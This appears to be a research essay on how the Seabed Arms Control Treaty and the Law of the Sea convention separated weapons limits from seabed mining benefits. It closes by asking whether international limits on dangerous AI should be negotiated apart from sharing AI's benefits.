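President Reagan ordered a review of the draft soon after taking office in 1981, and in July 1982 he announced that the United States would not sign. He objected to the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology and the advantages given to the Enterprise. He also thought the United States would have too little influence over the Authority's decisions. The strongest objection concerned future amendments. A review conference would meet fifteen years after commercial mining began, and if it failed to reach consensus within five years, three-quarters of the parties could change the mining system for everyone. An amendment could therefore bind the United States without the Senate's approval.

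The objections about cost were weaker, since nobody was mining and the production ceiling might never have restricted anyone. But the administration also objected on principle to an international body that would own a mining company, control output and regulate its own competitors, and adjusting the numbers would not have resolved that objection.

In March 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would treat the convention's rules on navigation and other traditional uses of the ocean as existing law, and he proclaimed a 200-mile economic zone. Washington thus claimed the gains it had sought from the package while rejecting the part it had been asked to accept in return. Many developing countries replied that transit passage was a new right that belonged only to countries that joined the convention. The bargaining history gave them a strong case, but they had no practical way to enforce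 it, because few coastal states would stop an American submarine in a strait over a dispute about seabed mining.

### What the 1994 Agreement changed

In November 1993, UNCLOS received the last of the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force, almost all of them from developing countries. The International Seabed Authority was therefore about to open without most of the governments that could pay for it or sponsor a mining company. Metal prices were low, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc had weakened support for state-run enterprises. The UN Secretary-General had been holding informal talks on Part XI since 1990, and in July 1994 the General Assembly adopted the resulting agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions.

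The title calls it an agreement on the "implementation" of Part XI, but it overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict:

| Subject | UNCLOS, 1982 | Implementation Agreement, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Member states finance its first mine | No duty to finance it, and it must start through joint ventures |
| Technology | Companies must sell it to the Enterprise | The Enterprise buys it on the open market or through joint ventures |
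| Production | A ceiling tied to nickel demand | No ceiling, and trade rules limit subsidies |
| Payments | Rates fixed in the convention, with a $1 million annual fee | The Authority sets the rates later |
| Amendment | A review conference could bind a dissenting party | That procedure no longer applies |
| Voting in the 36-member Council | Large majorities | Large majorities, and groups of states with special interests can block a decision |

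The last change gave industrial countries a veto. The four largest consumers of the relevant metals form one chamber of the Council, and the four largest investors in seabed mining form another. Any three members of either chamber can block a proposal. The Agreement also guarantees the United States a Council seat if it joins.

The principle of common heritage, the reserved sites and the duty to share benefits all survived. Developing countries lost most of the provisions that would have made the Enterprise a working company. In exchange, Germany, Japan, Britain and most other industrial countries joined the convention. The United States signed the Agreement in 1994, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention.

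The two tracks began with the same Maltese note of August 1967:

| | Seabed Arms Control Treaty | UNCLOS |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the text | 7 December 1970, by 104 to 2 with 2 abstentions | 30 April 1982, by 130 to 4 with 17 abstentions |
| Opening for signature | 11 February 1971 | 10 December 1982 |
| Entry into force | 18 May 1972 | 16 November 1994 |
| Time from Malta's note to entry into force | 4 years and 9 months | 27 years and 3 months |

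### "Peaceful purposes" again

Although the Assembly had left weapons to the Geneva committee, delegates argued about military use again at the law-of-the-sea conference. At the *67th meeting* (United Nations, 1976), on 23 April, Valencia Rodriguez of Ecuador said that the great powers valued the freedom of the high seas partly because they used the seas for non-peaceful purposes. He traced the meaning of "peaceful uses" to the Declaration of 1970. The American delegate repeated his government's 1968 position that the phrase allowed military activities in general, and added that the conference was not equipped to negotiate specific limits.

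The delegates wrote the phrase "peaceful purposes" into the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea without defining it. Article 88 reserves the high seas for peaceful purposes, and Article 141 opens the Area, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, to use "exclusively for peaceful purposes". Article 301, titled "Peaceful uses of the seas", requires states to refrain from any threat or use of force that would violate the UN Charter.

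Article 301 is the best evidence for the American reading because it is the only one of the three articles that describes what states may not do, and it repeats a rule they already had to follow. The word "exclusively" in Article 141 is evidence against that reading, since it seems to add nothing if every lawful military activity counts as peaceful. But navies have operated on the American reading ever since, and the UN Secretary-General reached a similar conclusion in a 1985 study.

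On that reading, the convention does not forbid naval exercises, submarine-tracking devices, conventional weapons on the seabed or missile submarines in the water above it. It also does not specifically ban nuclear weapons on the seabed, and only the 1971 treaty does so for the seabed as a whole.

The Authority cannot fill the gap. It may inspect mining installations, which Article 147 requires companies to use only for peaceful purposes, so a small part of Malta's idea about inspection survived. But its powers cover only the exploration and exploitation of minerals, so its inspectors would have no authority over a navy's listening device they found next to a mine.

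Under UNCLOS, one party can generally take another before a court or tribunal, but a government can exclude disputes over military activities by making a declaration under Article 298. Britain, China, France and Russia have all done so. The convention's rules still apply to those activities, so a government can still accuse another of breaking them.

Some coastal states responded to UNCLOS as they had responded to the weapons treaty. Brazil and India declared that foreign countries may not conduct military exercises in their economic zones without their consent, and several Western governments rejected this. UNCLOS gives a coastal state exclusive control over economic installations in its zone but does not mention military devices that don't affect the zone's resources, so the 1973 dispute over India's continental shelf remains unresolved.

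### The missing mining code

The Authority issued its first exploration contracts in 2001. By July 2026 it had issued 31 to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The group campaigns against seabed mining, but its count is public record. Most interest is in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule field between Hawaii and Mexico.

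An exploration contract does not allow commercial mining, which requires separate rules, known as the mining code. The Council must adopt the code by consensus, so a single member can delay it. In 2021 Nauru, which sponsors one of the contractors, invoked a clause of the 1994 Agreement that required the Council to finish the code within two years. The Council had not adopted it when the deadline passed in July 2023.

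The Council met from 13 to 24 July 2026 and again postponed its mining rules, but extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The Authority's whole annual session then ended without agreement, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026). More than 40 governments now oppose mining in international waters until scientists know more about the environmental risks. Their moratorium resembles the one of 1969, but the reason for it is now possible environmental damage rather than who would profit. Britain voted against the 1969 moratorium but supports the current one.

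### American licences

In 1980, while the law-of-the-sea conference was still meeting, the US Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The Act treats mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing, and disclaims US sovereignty over any part of the deep seabed or ownership of its resources.

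In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up these permits. Within days the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for permission to mine in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. Two other subsidiaries, NORI and TOML, hold exploration contracts from the Authority, so the company has been using both systems at once, though neither was designed for that.

NORI and TOML have since sued the Authority in the first contentious case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the law-of-the-sea tribunal in Hamburg. The chamber has already issued orders on provisional measures. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the case as the first judicial test of the legal limits on the Authority's discretion.

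NOAA has certified The Metals Company's application for an exploration licence but has not yet granted the licence. Two conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September 2026, saying the agency had not released any of the relevant documents to the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects decisions on both its exploration licence and its commercial permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). On 4 December, Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026) announced that NOAA had found its application for an exploration licence fully compliant.

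Whether the United States may do this depends on the question the 1970 Declaration left open. Most governments regard the ban on appropriating the seabed as customary law, which would bind the United States even though it has not joined UNCLOS. The United States voted for the Declaration but maintained that it was agreeing to principles for a future treaty. Its consistent objections to Part XI give it a serious argument that Part XI does not bind it.

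Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, avoids that argument by separating pollution from ownership. He argues that the duties to prevent harm and assess environmental impact do not depend on the mining bargain in Part XI, and bind the United States as customary law whoever owns the nodules. The sediment that mining machines stir up will drift beyond the licensed area. Mathlouthi also found a gap between treaties, because the 1972 London Convention on dumping at sea leaves out waste from seabed mining, which its drafters assumed a seabed regime would deal with. His argument is useful because it does not depend on agreement about common heritage, although no international court can compel the United States to answer it without its consent.

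A separate American programme covers seabed that undisputedly belongs to the United States. In November 2026 the government awarded its first exploration leases in federal waters. A private company bid $6 million, or about 19 cents an acre, for access to 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). Because this is national seabed, the common heritage principle gives other countries no share of the money.

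### Revenue so far

The Authority has collected application and administrative fees, which help pay its running costs, and contractors have trained scientists and engineers from developing countries. The Authority has distributed no royalties, because nobody has begun commercial mining in the Area. The payments that UNCLOS requires for production on the outer continental shelf, beyond 200 miles, have not started either.

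American law also once provided for sharing seabed mining revenue. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 came with a small tax on seabed minerals, with the proceeds to go into a trust fund for other countries if the United States joined a seabed treaty within ten years. The tax expired in 1990 without raising any money. President Trump's executive order of April 2025 asked officials to report on whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism would be feasible.

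## Did separation make the weapons treaty possible, and what did it cost?

Separation probably made the Seabed Arms Control Treaty quicker to negotiate, but it was not the only reason governments could agree. Two other explanations are that neither superpower planned to put nuclear weapons on the seabed, and that both needed an arms control success after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Each explanation predicts a different course for the talks.

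### Was separation the cause?

The course of the talks roughly fits the view that separation produced the treaty, because they slowed down when ownership and maritime boundaries came up. The superpowers proposed incompatible drafts in the spring of 1969 and had a joint draft by 7 October. Finishing the text took almost eleven more months, much of it spent on coastal zones, the continental shelf and the rights of coastal states during inspections. Without a boundary that applied only to the weapons ban, they would also have had to settle the width of the territorial sea, which took until 1982.

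But separation does not explain the biggest step in the talks, the Soviet decision in August 1969 to stop insisting on full demilitarization. The superpowers would have disagreed about that in any forum. Combining the subjects also did not always cause delay. The Declaration of Principles covered ownership, revenue and peaceful use together, and the General Assembly adopted it only ten days after approving the weapons treaty. The Declaration was much easier to accept because it was general and not a treaty. Still, the weapons treaty may have been quick partly because it required so little of any state.

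Besides changing the agenda, the move to Geneva put the text before 26 governments instead of the 42 on the UN Seabed Committee, and gave the superpowers control of the drafting. A committee that dealt only with weapons but voted by majority might have insisted on demilitarization. Nobody tried such a committee, so it is hard to separate the effect of splitting the subjects from the effect of superpower control.

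### Was it easy because nobody wanted the weapons?

If this explanation is right, governments should have had no weapons programmes to cancel, and should have kept nuclear weapons off the seabed even where the treaty allowed them. The Pentagon conceded in 1968 that the ban would not cover any current or projected American weapon. The UN General Assembly's *General and Complete Disarmament* (1989), a draft resolution on the treaty's third review conference, notes that all parties had confirmed that they had placed no nuclear weapons on the seabed "outside the zone of application of the Treaty" and did not intend to. The draft separately notes that the parties had obeyed the ban, so this statement most likely refers to the 12-mile coastal belt, where a coastal state may legally place nuclear weapons.

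The treaty also left alone what navies did want, including the American devices for tracking submarines. This fits the explanation well.

But the superpowers had no firm plans for seabed weapons in 1966 either, when American officials first discussed limiting them, without result. The lack of plans therefore cannot explain why agreement came three years later. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also opposed any treaty, so they saw drawbacks to a ban.

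The failure to ban radiological weapons is further evidence that a lack of interest in a weapon is not enough to produce a treaty banning it. These weapons would scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and nobody was known to have any. According to the United Nations disarmament yearbook (1983), the General Assembly first took up the subject in 1969, on Malta's initiative. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted an agreed proposal in July 1979, and some delegations expected to finish a treaty quickly.

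In 1981 Sweden proposed that the treaty also prohibit attacks on civilian nuclear installations, which could release massive amounts of radioactivity. Most of the non-aligned members of the Geneva committee insisted on combining the two subjects, while Britain, France and the Soviet Union wanted to keep them separate. A West German delegate who had chaired the working group complained that some countries were also demanding wide access to nuclear technology and that others were using the treaty to seek new disarmament obligations for the nuclear powers. By 1983 the talks had nearly stalled, and governments have never concluded the treaty.

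The superpowers had avoided a similar problem on the seabed, where a dispute about peaceful benefits could have delayed a ban on weapons nobody had. This is good evidence that separation helped, although two other things had changed by the 1980s. In 1979, a larger Committee on Disarmament without American and Soviet co-chairmen had replaced the old one, and relations between the two countries were much worse. The American delegation thought the linkages had more to do with the "character of the Committee" than with the treaty.

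### Did the superpowers need a result?

If they did, we would expect American and Soviet officials to have hurried and been willing to make concessions to finish on time. In March 1969 Smith asked Kissinger for authority to propose a specific ban (*Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, 1969). He thought this far better than having American delegates merely examine the "vital factors" of a possible agreement. On 3 July President Nixon publicly set the goal of presenting a seabed measure to that autumn's General Assembly.

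By September the Geneva committee had stayed in session past its planned recess, hoping for a quick joint draft. Smith told Rogers that the treaty could give the United States a positive achievement at the Assembly, where it might have little to report on chemical and biological weapons or on the strategic arms talks.

Smith did not mention the Non-Proliferation Treaty in either paper. The State Department connected it with the seabed, but as a guess about Soviet motives. The dates are consistent with a connection, since the treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970, when many countries were deciding whether to join. But the American documents are better evidence that Washington wanted some success in Geneva than that the treaty was the reason.

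The need for a result also does not explain why the superpowers chose the seabed, since a ban on all nuclear tests would have impressed other governments much more. They chose it because a ban there required them to give up so little. The need for a result therefore explains the treaty only in combination with the lack of interest in seabed weapons.

All three causes probably mattered, but the lack of plans for seabed weapons mattered most. Even if the Assembly had insisted on one negotiation, the superpowers could have kept minerals out of the talks by agreeing on a ban between themselves. They did something similar in June 1979, when they signed SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear arms. According to the United Nations, each side promised not to develop, test or deploy launchers for ballistic or cruise missiles on the seabed, including the beds of internal waters. This went further than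 the 1971 treaty, which exempts a coastal state's own 12-mile belt, but SALT II never entered into force. Without the Geneva talks, the realistic outcomes were therefore a bilateral agreement or no agreement, and Malta's single treaty was much less likely.

### Full demilitarization and Article V

Several members of the Geneva committee accepted the joint draft reluctantly. On 23 October 1969, Dugersuren of Mongolia regretted that a plan to demilitarize the seabed had shrunk to arms control, according to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Forty-Fifth Meeting* (1969). He argued that demilitarization was basically preventive, so it should be easier than getting countries to give up weapons they already had. He thought the main governments could reach full agreement "without great difficulty" if they had the political will.

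Dugersuren underestimated the problem, because the United States already had tracking devices on the seabed and did not intend to remove them. It had refused full demilitarization in New York in 1968, before the treaty negotiations in Geneva. Separation therefore did not cause the loss of demilitarization, although it made it harder for the Assembly's majority to keep pressing for it.

Ahmed of Pakistan would have preferred a total ban with an exception for purely defensive installations, but he accepted the draft as "only a first but a significant step". Roshchin had presented the draft to the CCD in similar terms, as a way to settle the most important part of demilitarization before negotiating the rest.

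The October draft promised those further negotiations only in its preamble. Sweden proposed a separate article, which Mongolia and Pakistan supported, and the negotiators added it as Article V. Mongolia's Dugersuren had asked for a commitment to negotiate a complete ban on military use of the seabed, but in Article V the parties promise only to keep negotiating on further disarmament measures that would prevent an arms race there. A government that saw no such arms race could conclude that it had nothing to negotiate.

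American officials had never been keen on the promise. In September 1969 Smith advised Rogers to "take the sting out" of the Soviet version by tying future talks to general and complete disarmament, a goal no government expected to reach soon. He thought some reference to the earlier Soviet position would help Moscow save face.

The parties reviewed the treaty in 1977, 1983 and 1989. The 42 parties that attended the 1977 conference reaffirmed Article V and asked the Geneva committee to consider further measures promptly. In 1978 the Soviet Union said it was ready to discuss how to begin. The United States answered that it had seen no evidence of an arms race on the seabed, saw little prospect of one, and did not think any forum needed to consider further measures. In 1979 the committee agreed that the subject came under "collateral measures", the same vague agenda heading as in 1968.

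According to the United Nations, 45 of the treaty's 73 parties attended the 1983 conference. They agreed that negotiations under Article V "have not yet taken place" and repeated their request. Many non-aligned and socialist countries wanted talks to begin, while Western countries generally saw no need for them.

The parties also disagreed about whether new technology required further limits. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union reported that they knew of no relevant developments since 1977, which several other parties found hard to believe. Sweden pointed out that companies were developing seabed equipment that navies could use directly. Sweden, the Netherlands and Hungary each proposed a different body to collect information. Britain and the United States opposed all three proposals, and the Soviet Union opposed the Swedish and Dutch ones. Without independent information, countries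 that suspected an arms race had no good way to show that one was beginning.

The 1989 conference again reaffirmed Article V. A draft resolution then asked the Geneva negotiators to consider further measures and asked the Secretary-General to report on seabed technology by 1992 and every three years after that. The Assembly adopted its resolution on the conference without a vote on 15 December, according to the UN General Assembly's *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (1989). The parties had planned a fourth conference for 1996 or later, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Seabed Arms Control Treaty* reports that in 1992 the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva committee's successor, judged further reviews unnecessary.

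Article V therefore produced repeated requests but no negotiations. Once the treaty was in force, the countries that wanted full demilitarization had nothing to offer the United States in return. They had little to offer before then either, so the failure of Article V is weak evidence that they should have held out in 1970.

### Did poorer countries lose a bargaining chip?

A more serious objection is that separation weakened developing countries' bargaining position on seabed minerals. In a single negotiation, they could have used their majority in the Assembly to withhold the Assembly's endorsement of the weapons treaty until they got better terms on mining. Because the negotiations were separate, they could trade their votes only for changes to the weapons treaty.

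Their votes gave them some influence, since the co-chairmen improved the text for coastal states after the Assembly withheld its approval in December 1969. But the co-chairmen made those changes to win an endorsement they wanted but did not strictly need, because the treaty required only 22 ratifications to enter into force, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, with a few close partners, could have supplied them. Refusal by the other countries would have denied the superpowers a diplomatic success without making either of them less safe.

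A threat to block the treaty would have been especially weak against the United States, because the Joint Chiefs would have been happy to see it fail. If getting the treaty had meant accepting a powerful mining agency, the United States could have dropped the treaty without losing anything it planned to use.

Developing countries later had much more leverage, because the US Navy badly wanted free passage through straits. They accepted free passage in exchange for a mining system in the UNCLOS package, and in 1982 President Reagan refused to sign anyway. Consent to a minor weapons ban would hardly have gained them more. In 1970, President Nixon had offered to share some seabed revenue. A defender of linkage could argue that this made 1970 a better moment to bargain, but Nixon made the offer without any trade over weapons, so it is unclear what linkage would have added.

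The radiological talks show the danger of using such leverage. Sweden openly said it wanted a single treaty so that the negotiations on attacks against nuclear installations would succeed. The superpowers did not value the radiological ban enough to accept that condition, and Sweden got neither agreement.

At the 1983 review conference for the seabed treaty, some developing countries tried to reintroduce the issue of seabed minerals. They wanted the final declaration to recall that UNCLOS had declared the resources of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. Some Western countries refused, and the conference settled for a sentence about the interest of all states, "including specifically the interest of developing States", in peaceful use of the seabed. By then the developing countries could withhold only their agreement to the declaration.

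International inspection was a clearer loss. Ahmed told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament that the verification article was a secure system for the two superpowers but had very limited value for most other countries, because few of them could inspect the seabed with their own equipment. The agency Malta proposed would have employed inspectors on behalf of all countries. In 1983 Japan, Morocco and Romania still wanted international help with verification, while the treaty's three depositary governments still considered the existing rules adequate. But if the weapons ban had waited for an agency, it would have been delayed until the International Seabed Authority opened in 1994.

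### Was a modest treaty better than none?

Supporters argued that a small ban was worth having while it was still easy to get. *Seabed Treaty (1971)* records that President Nixon wanted to prevent an arms race "before it has a chance to start". The president of the 1983 conference, Huslid of Norway, acknowledged criticism that this was not the most important disarmament treaty, but pointed out that it kept weapons of mass destruction off the floor of an area covering two thirds of the globe. By June 2010 the treaty had 97 parties, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

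The United States went further in 1978 and credited the treaty with preventing a seabed arms race in general. That claim is doubtful, because the treaty does not restrict conventional weapons and neither superpower had been about to deploy nuclear ones. Its more likely benefit was to restrict future nuclear deployments. General Wheeler had wanted to keep the option of seabed missiles for the next twenty years, but after 1972 the United States would have had to withdraw from the treaty before placing them beyond the coastal belt.

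A weak treaty can still do harm if it replaces a better one. American officials had hoped that seabed talks would reduce the pressure for a ban on nuclear tests. Argentina similarly complained in 1983, about the talks on radiological weapons, that governments were pretending to negotiate over weapons that did not exist while refusing to act on real threats. But the countries that wanted a test ban kept asking for one after 1971, so the seabed treaty does not seem to have distracted them much. It was probably better than nothing, mainly because other countries gave up so little for it.

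### Three other treaties

Negotiators handled military limits and peaceful benefits differently in three other treaties. The starting dates below are approximate because governments usually discuss a subject for some time before anyone proposes a text.

| Treaty | Treatment of benefits | From opening proposal to entry into force | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Minerals left for later | May 1958 to June 1961, about 3 years | Nearly 60 |
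| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Peaceful nuclear technology promised in the same text | August 1965 to March 1970, about 4½ years | About 190 |
| Seabed Arms Control Treaty | Minerals negotiated elsewhere | August 1967 to May 1972, under 5 years | 97 in June 2010 |
| Moon Agreement | Common heritage and arms limits in the same text | 1970 to July 1984, about 14 years | 17 |

The Antarctic Treaty is the best precedent for separation. Its twelve original parties left minerals out of it, because they would have raised the question of who owned the land, and included a clause protecting their rival positions on ownership. The seabed negotiators later copied part of that clause. The Antarctic parties still agreed to full demilitarization, so separation need not lead to weak limits. The minerals question came back in the 1980s, when Malaysia led a campaign at the United Nations against leaving Antarctica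 to a small group of governments. The treaty's parties finished a mining convention in 1988 but abandoned it after Australia and France turned against it. In 1991 they agreed to prohibit mining instead, so there has been no revenue to share.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty combined limits and benefits and took about as long as the seabed treaty. In return for forgoing nuclear weapons, countries without them gained recognition of their right to peaceful nuclear energy and a promise of help from other parties, though the treaty does not specify how much. These countries had leverage because the treaty could not work unless they accepted its restrictions. The seabed ban mainly restricted the two superpowers, so other countries had much less to bargain with.

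The Moon Agreement came closest to Malta's original plan. It prohibits weapons of mass destruction and military bases on the Moon, declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, and commits its parties to set up a system for sharing them once mining becomes feasible. The United States, Russia and China have not joined. Disagreement over common heritage held up the talks in the 1970s and later deterred many governments from joining, which suggests that combining the subjects hindered the treaty. But the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already contained the main limits on weapons, so a government that disliked the rules on resources lost little security by staying out.

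Four treaties are too few to settle whether separation works, especially as they differ in many other ways. Twelve governments wrote the Antarctic Treaty, while the whole membership of the United Nations could debate the Moon Agreement. The negotiators also faced different military interests and different relations between Washington and Moscow. The number of parties is also a poor measure of success, since 17 parties that included every country able to reach the Moon would matter more than 97 that did not. The table also leaves out negotiations that failed. Adding the radiological talks would strengthen the case for separation, but talks on banning all nuclear tests, which involved no dispute over sharing benefits, made little progress in these years because the nuclear powers wanted to keep testing.

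## Should limits on dangerous AI be negotiated apart from the sharing of AI's benefits?

No worldwide treaty limits advanced AI, but by December 2026 governments were discussing its dangers in several forums, some of which also deal with sharing its benefits. Governments therefore face a choice like the one Malta gave them in 1967, when they could have negotiated over seabed weapons and minerals together.

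### Where governments discuss AI

The United Nations mostly discusses AI safety and the sharing of AI's benefits together. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every member state, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026), the programme covered AI's opportunities and risks, "AI divides", and human oversight of AI systems. Two civil-society coalitions wanted more emphasis on development and, in APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), asked the Dialogue for an approach led by the Global South.

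The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also works on both subjects. Its preliminary report in July assessed opportunities as well as risks, and in November it published a brief on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use and test AI. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the panel sees value in countries testing AI systems in their own languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them. A country that can run such tests gets a safer and more useful product, so testing capacity belongs to both subjects.

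On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, with support so that every country could apply them. Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had said beforehand that the framework is "not a treaty" and "not regulation", and that countries could use it to build their own safety institutions (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

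Although Bridgetown was a safety summit, one of its roundtables covered access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, to give countries a basic level of computing power. The Finnish transport ministry counted sharing benefits more evenly as part of the summit's main message, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* (2026).

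The organisers left military uses out. Guterres raised them in the Security Council the next day and repeated his call to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). UN officials are therefore separating weapons from civilian AI, while keeping civilian safety and benefits largely together. This is closer to the seabed split than separating AI safety from AI benefits would be, because the Geneva committee also dealt only with weapons.

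The Paris Call of 9 November is the closest to a text on safety alone. Its text, published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models (the most advanced ones), accountability for everyone involved, and sharing information about serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut down models under their control. The ministry lists nine governments and nine companies, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. By the Bridgetown summit, President Macron of France counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

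The signatories want advanced AI to be "widely available to all", but they promise no money, chips or access to models. Other countries would mainly gain evaluation methods and results, some of them in a public repository. At Bridgetown, Macron brought trade back into the discussion by arguing that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Call's principles.

The United States and China have changed which subjects they discuss together. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that AI came up in September during consultations on economic and trade issues. A few days later, the two presidents agreed on a dialogue about AI's "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the dialogue, and neither announcement mentions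 sharing the benefits with other countries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the agreement was part of a package that also covered trade and military crisis communications.

By November the arrangement seemed to separate the issues more. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover pre-release model testing and human control of the technology. Tariffs go to a separate Board of Trade and market access to a Board of Investment, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

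| Forum | Safety | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Risks and human oversight | On the same agenda |
| UN Secretary-General's framework | Testing, safeguards and oversight | Help with applying the framework, and a separate fund |
| Paris Call | Evaluation, accountability and incident reports | A general aim, without money or chips |
| US–China dialogue | Testing, human control and incident alerts | On the agenda, but separate boards handle trade and investment |

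A dispute over chips soon tested whether Washington and Beijing could keep the two issues separate. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on selling AI chips to data centres abroad. The department also began to require licences for shipments to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, citing a high risk that chips would be diverted to China. China's foreign ministry called this economic coercion, according to *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (Xinhua, 2026). *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry accused the United States of departing from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures.

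The presidents still met in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). So the two governments could reach a limited understanding on safety while openly quarrelling about chips, though this one didn't require either to change anything about its AI industry.

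### What the proposals would limit and share

Most proposals for limiting dangerous AI focus on training, in which a developer builds a model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips. Training is usually measured by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, it takes. More computing generally produces a more capable model, so a FLOP threshold helps identify models that may be dangerous.

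Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found compute thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. They recommend a treaty requiring developers who exceed a compute threshold to undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

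Scholefield and colleagues treat "incentivisation", or giving countries reasons to join, as one of five processes related to an agreement. They leave global inequality out of their review because the proposals do not directly apply to it. This is already a form of separation. Negotiators would discuss benefits that persuade countries to join and leave the wider distribution of AI's gains to others. The two would be hard to keep apart in practice, because a government offered chips in return for signing will want to negotiate the number it receives.

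Some proposals in the review would put the most powerful models under an international laboratory. Tolga Bilge suggests a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10^24. Such a laboratory would resemble the agency that Malta wanted for the seabed. Its members would have to decide who could use its models and who would receive the income, so a measure meant to improve safety would also create new benefits to divide.

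A more restrictive plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China to stop the development of AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. It would work as follows:

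- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.
- The coalition also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the ceiling. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train another one on that scale.

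Scher and colleagues discuss benefits mainly as a way to attract members. They expect most countries to join after understanding the risks, and would encourage others with security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use". Countries that still refused could face economic sanctions. The coalition would also control exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment, so it would offer chips to countries that joined and withhold them from those that refused. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, and they outline a staged version that builds up to the full agreement.

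The effect of benefit-sharing on safety depends on its form. Paying poorer countries from a tax on AI companies would have no direct effect on which models exist. Letting them use a model on the developer's servers has some effect, but the developer can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Supplying chips and training engineers has the largest effect, because it helps more countries build powerful models and adds sites that inspectors must watch. The regional pools from the Bridgetown summit are meant for a basic level of computing, but under Scher and colleagues' plan even a pool of 17 H100 chips would need monitoring.

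### Separate talks, one bargain or linked talks

Speed is the best reason to negotiate safety separately. The seabed weapons treaty took effect 22 years before UNCLOS did. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. If estimates like these are right, an agreement that takes decades would come too late. But they also suggest that a separate US–China agreement would only provide time to bring in other countries, which may then ask what they would get in return for joining.

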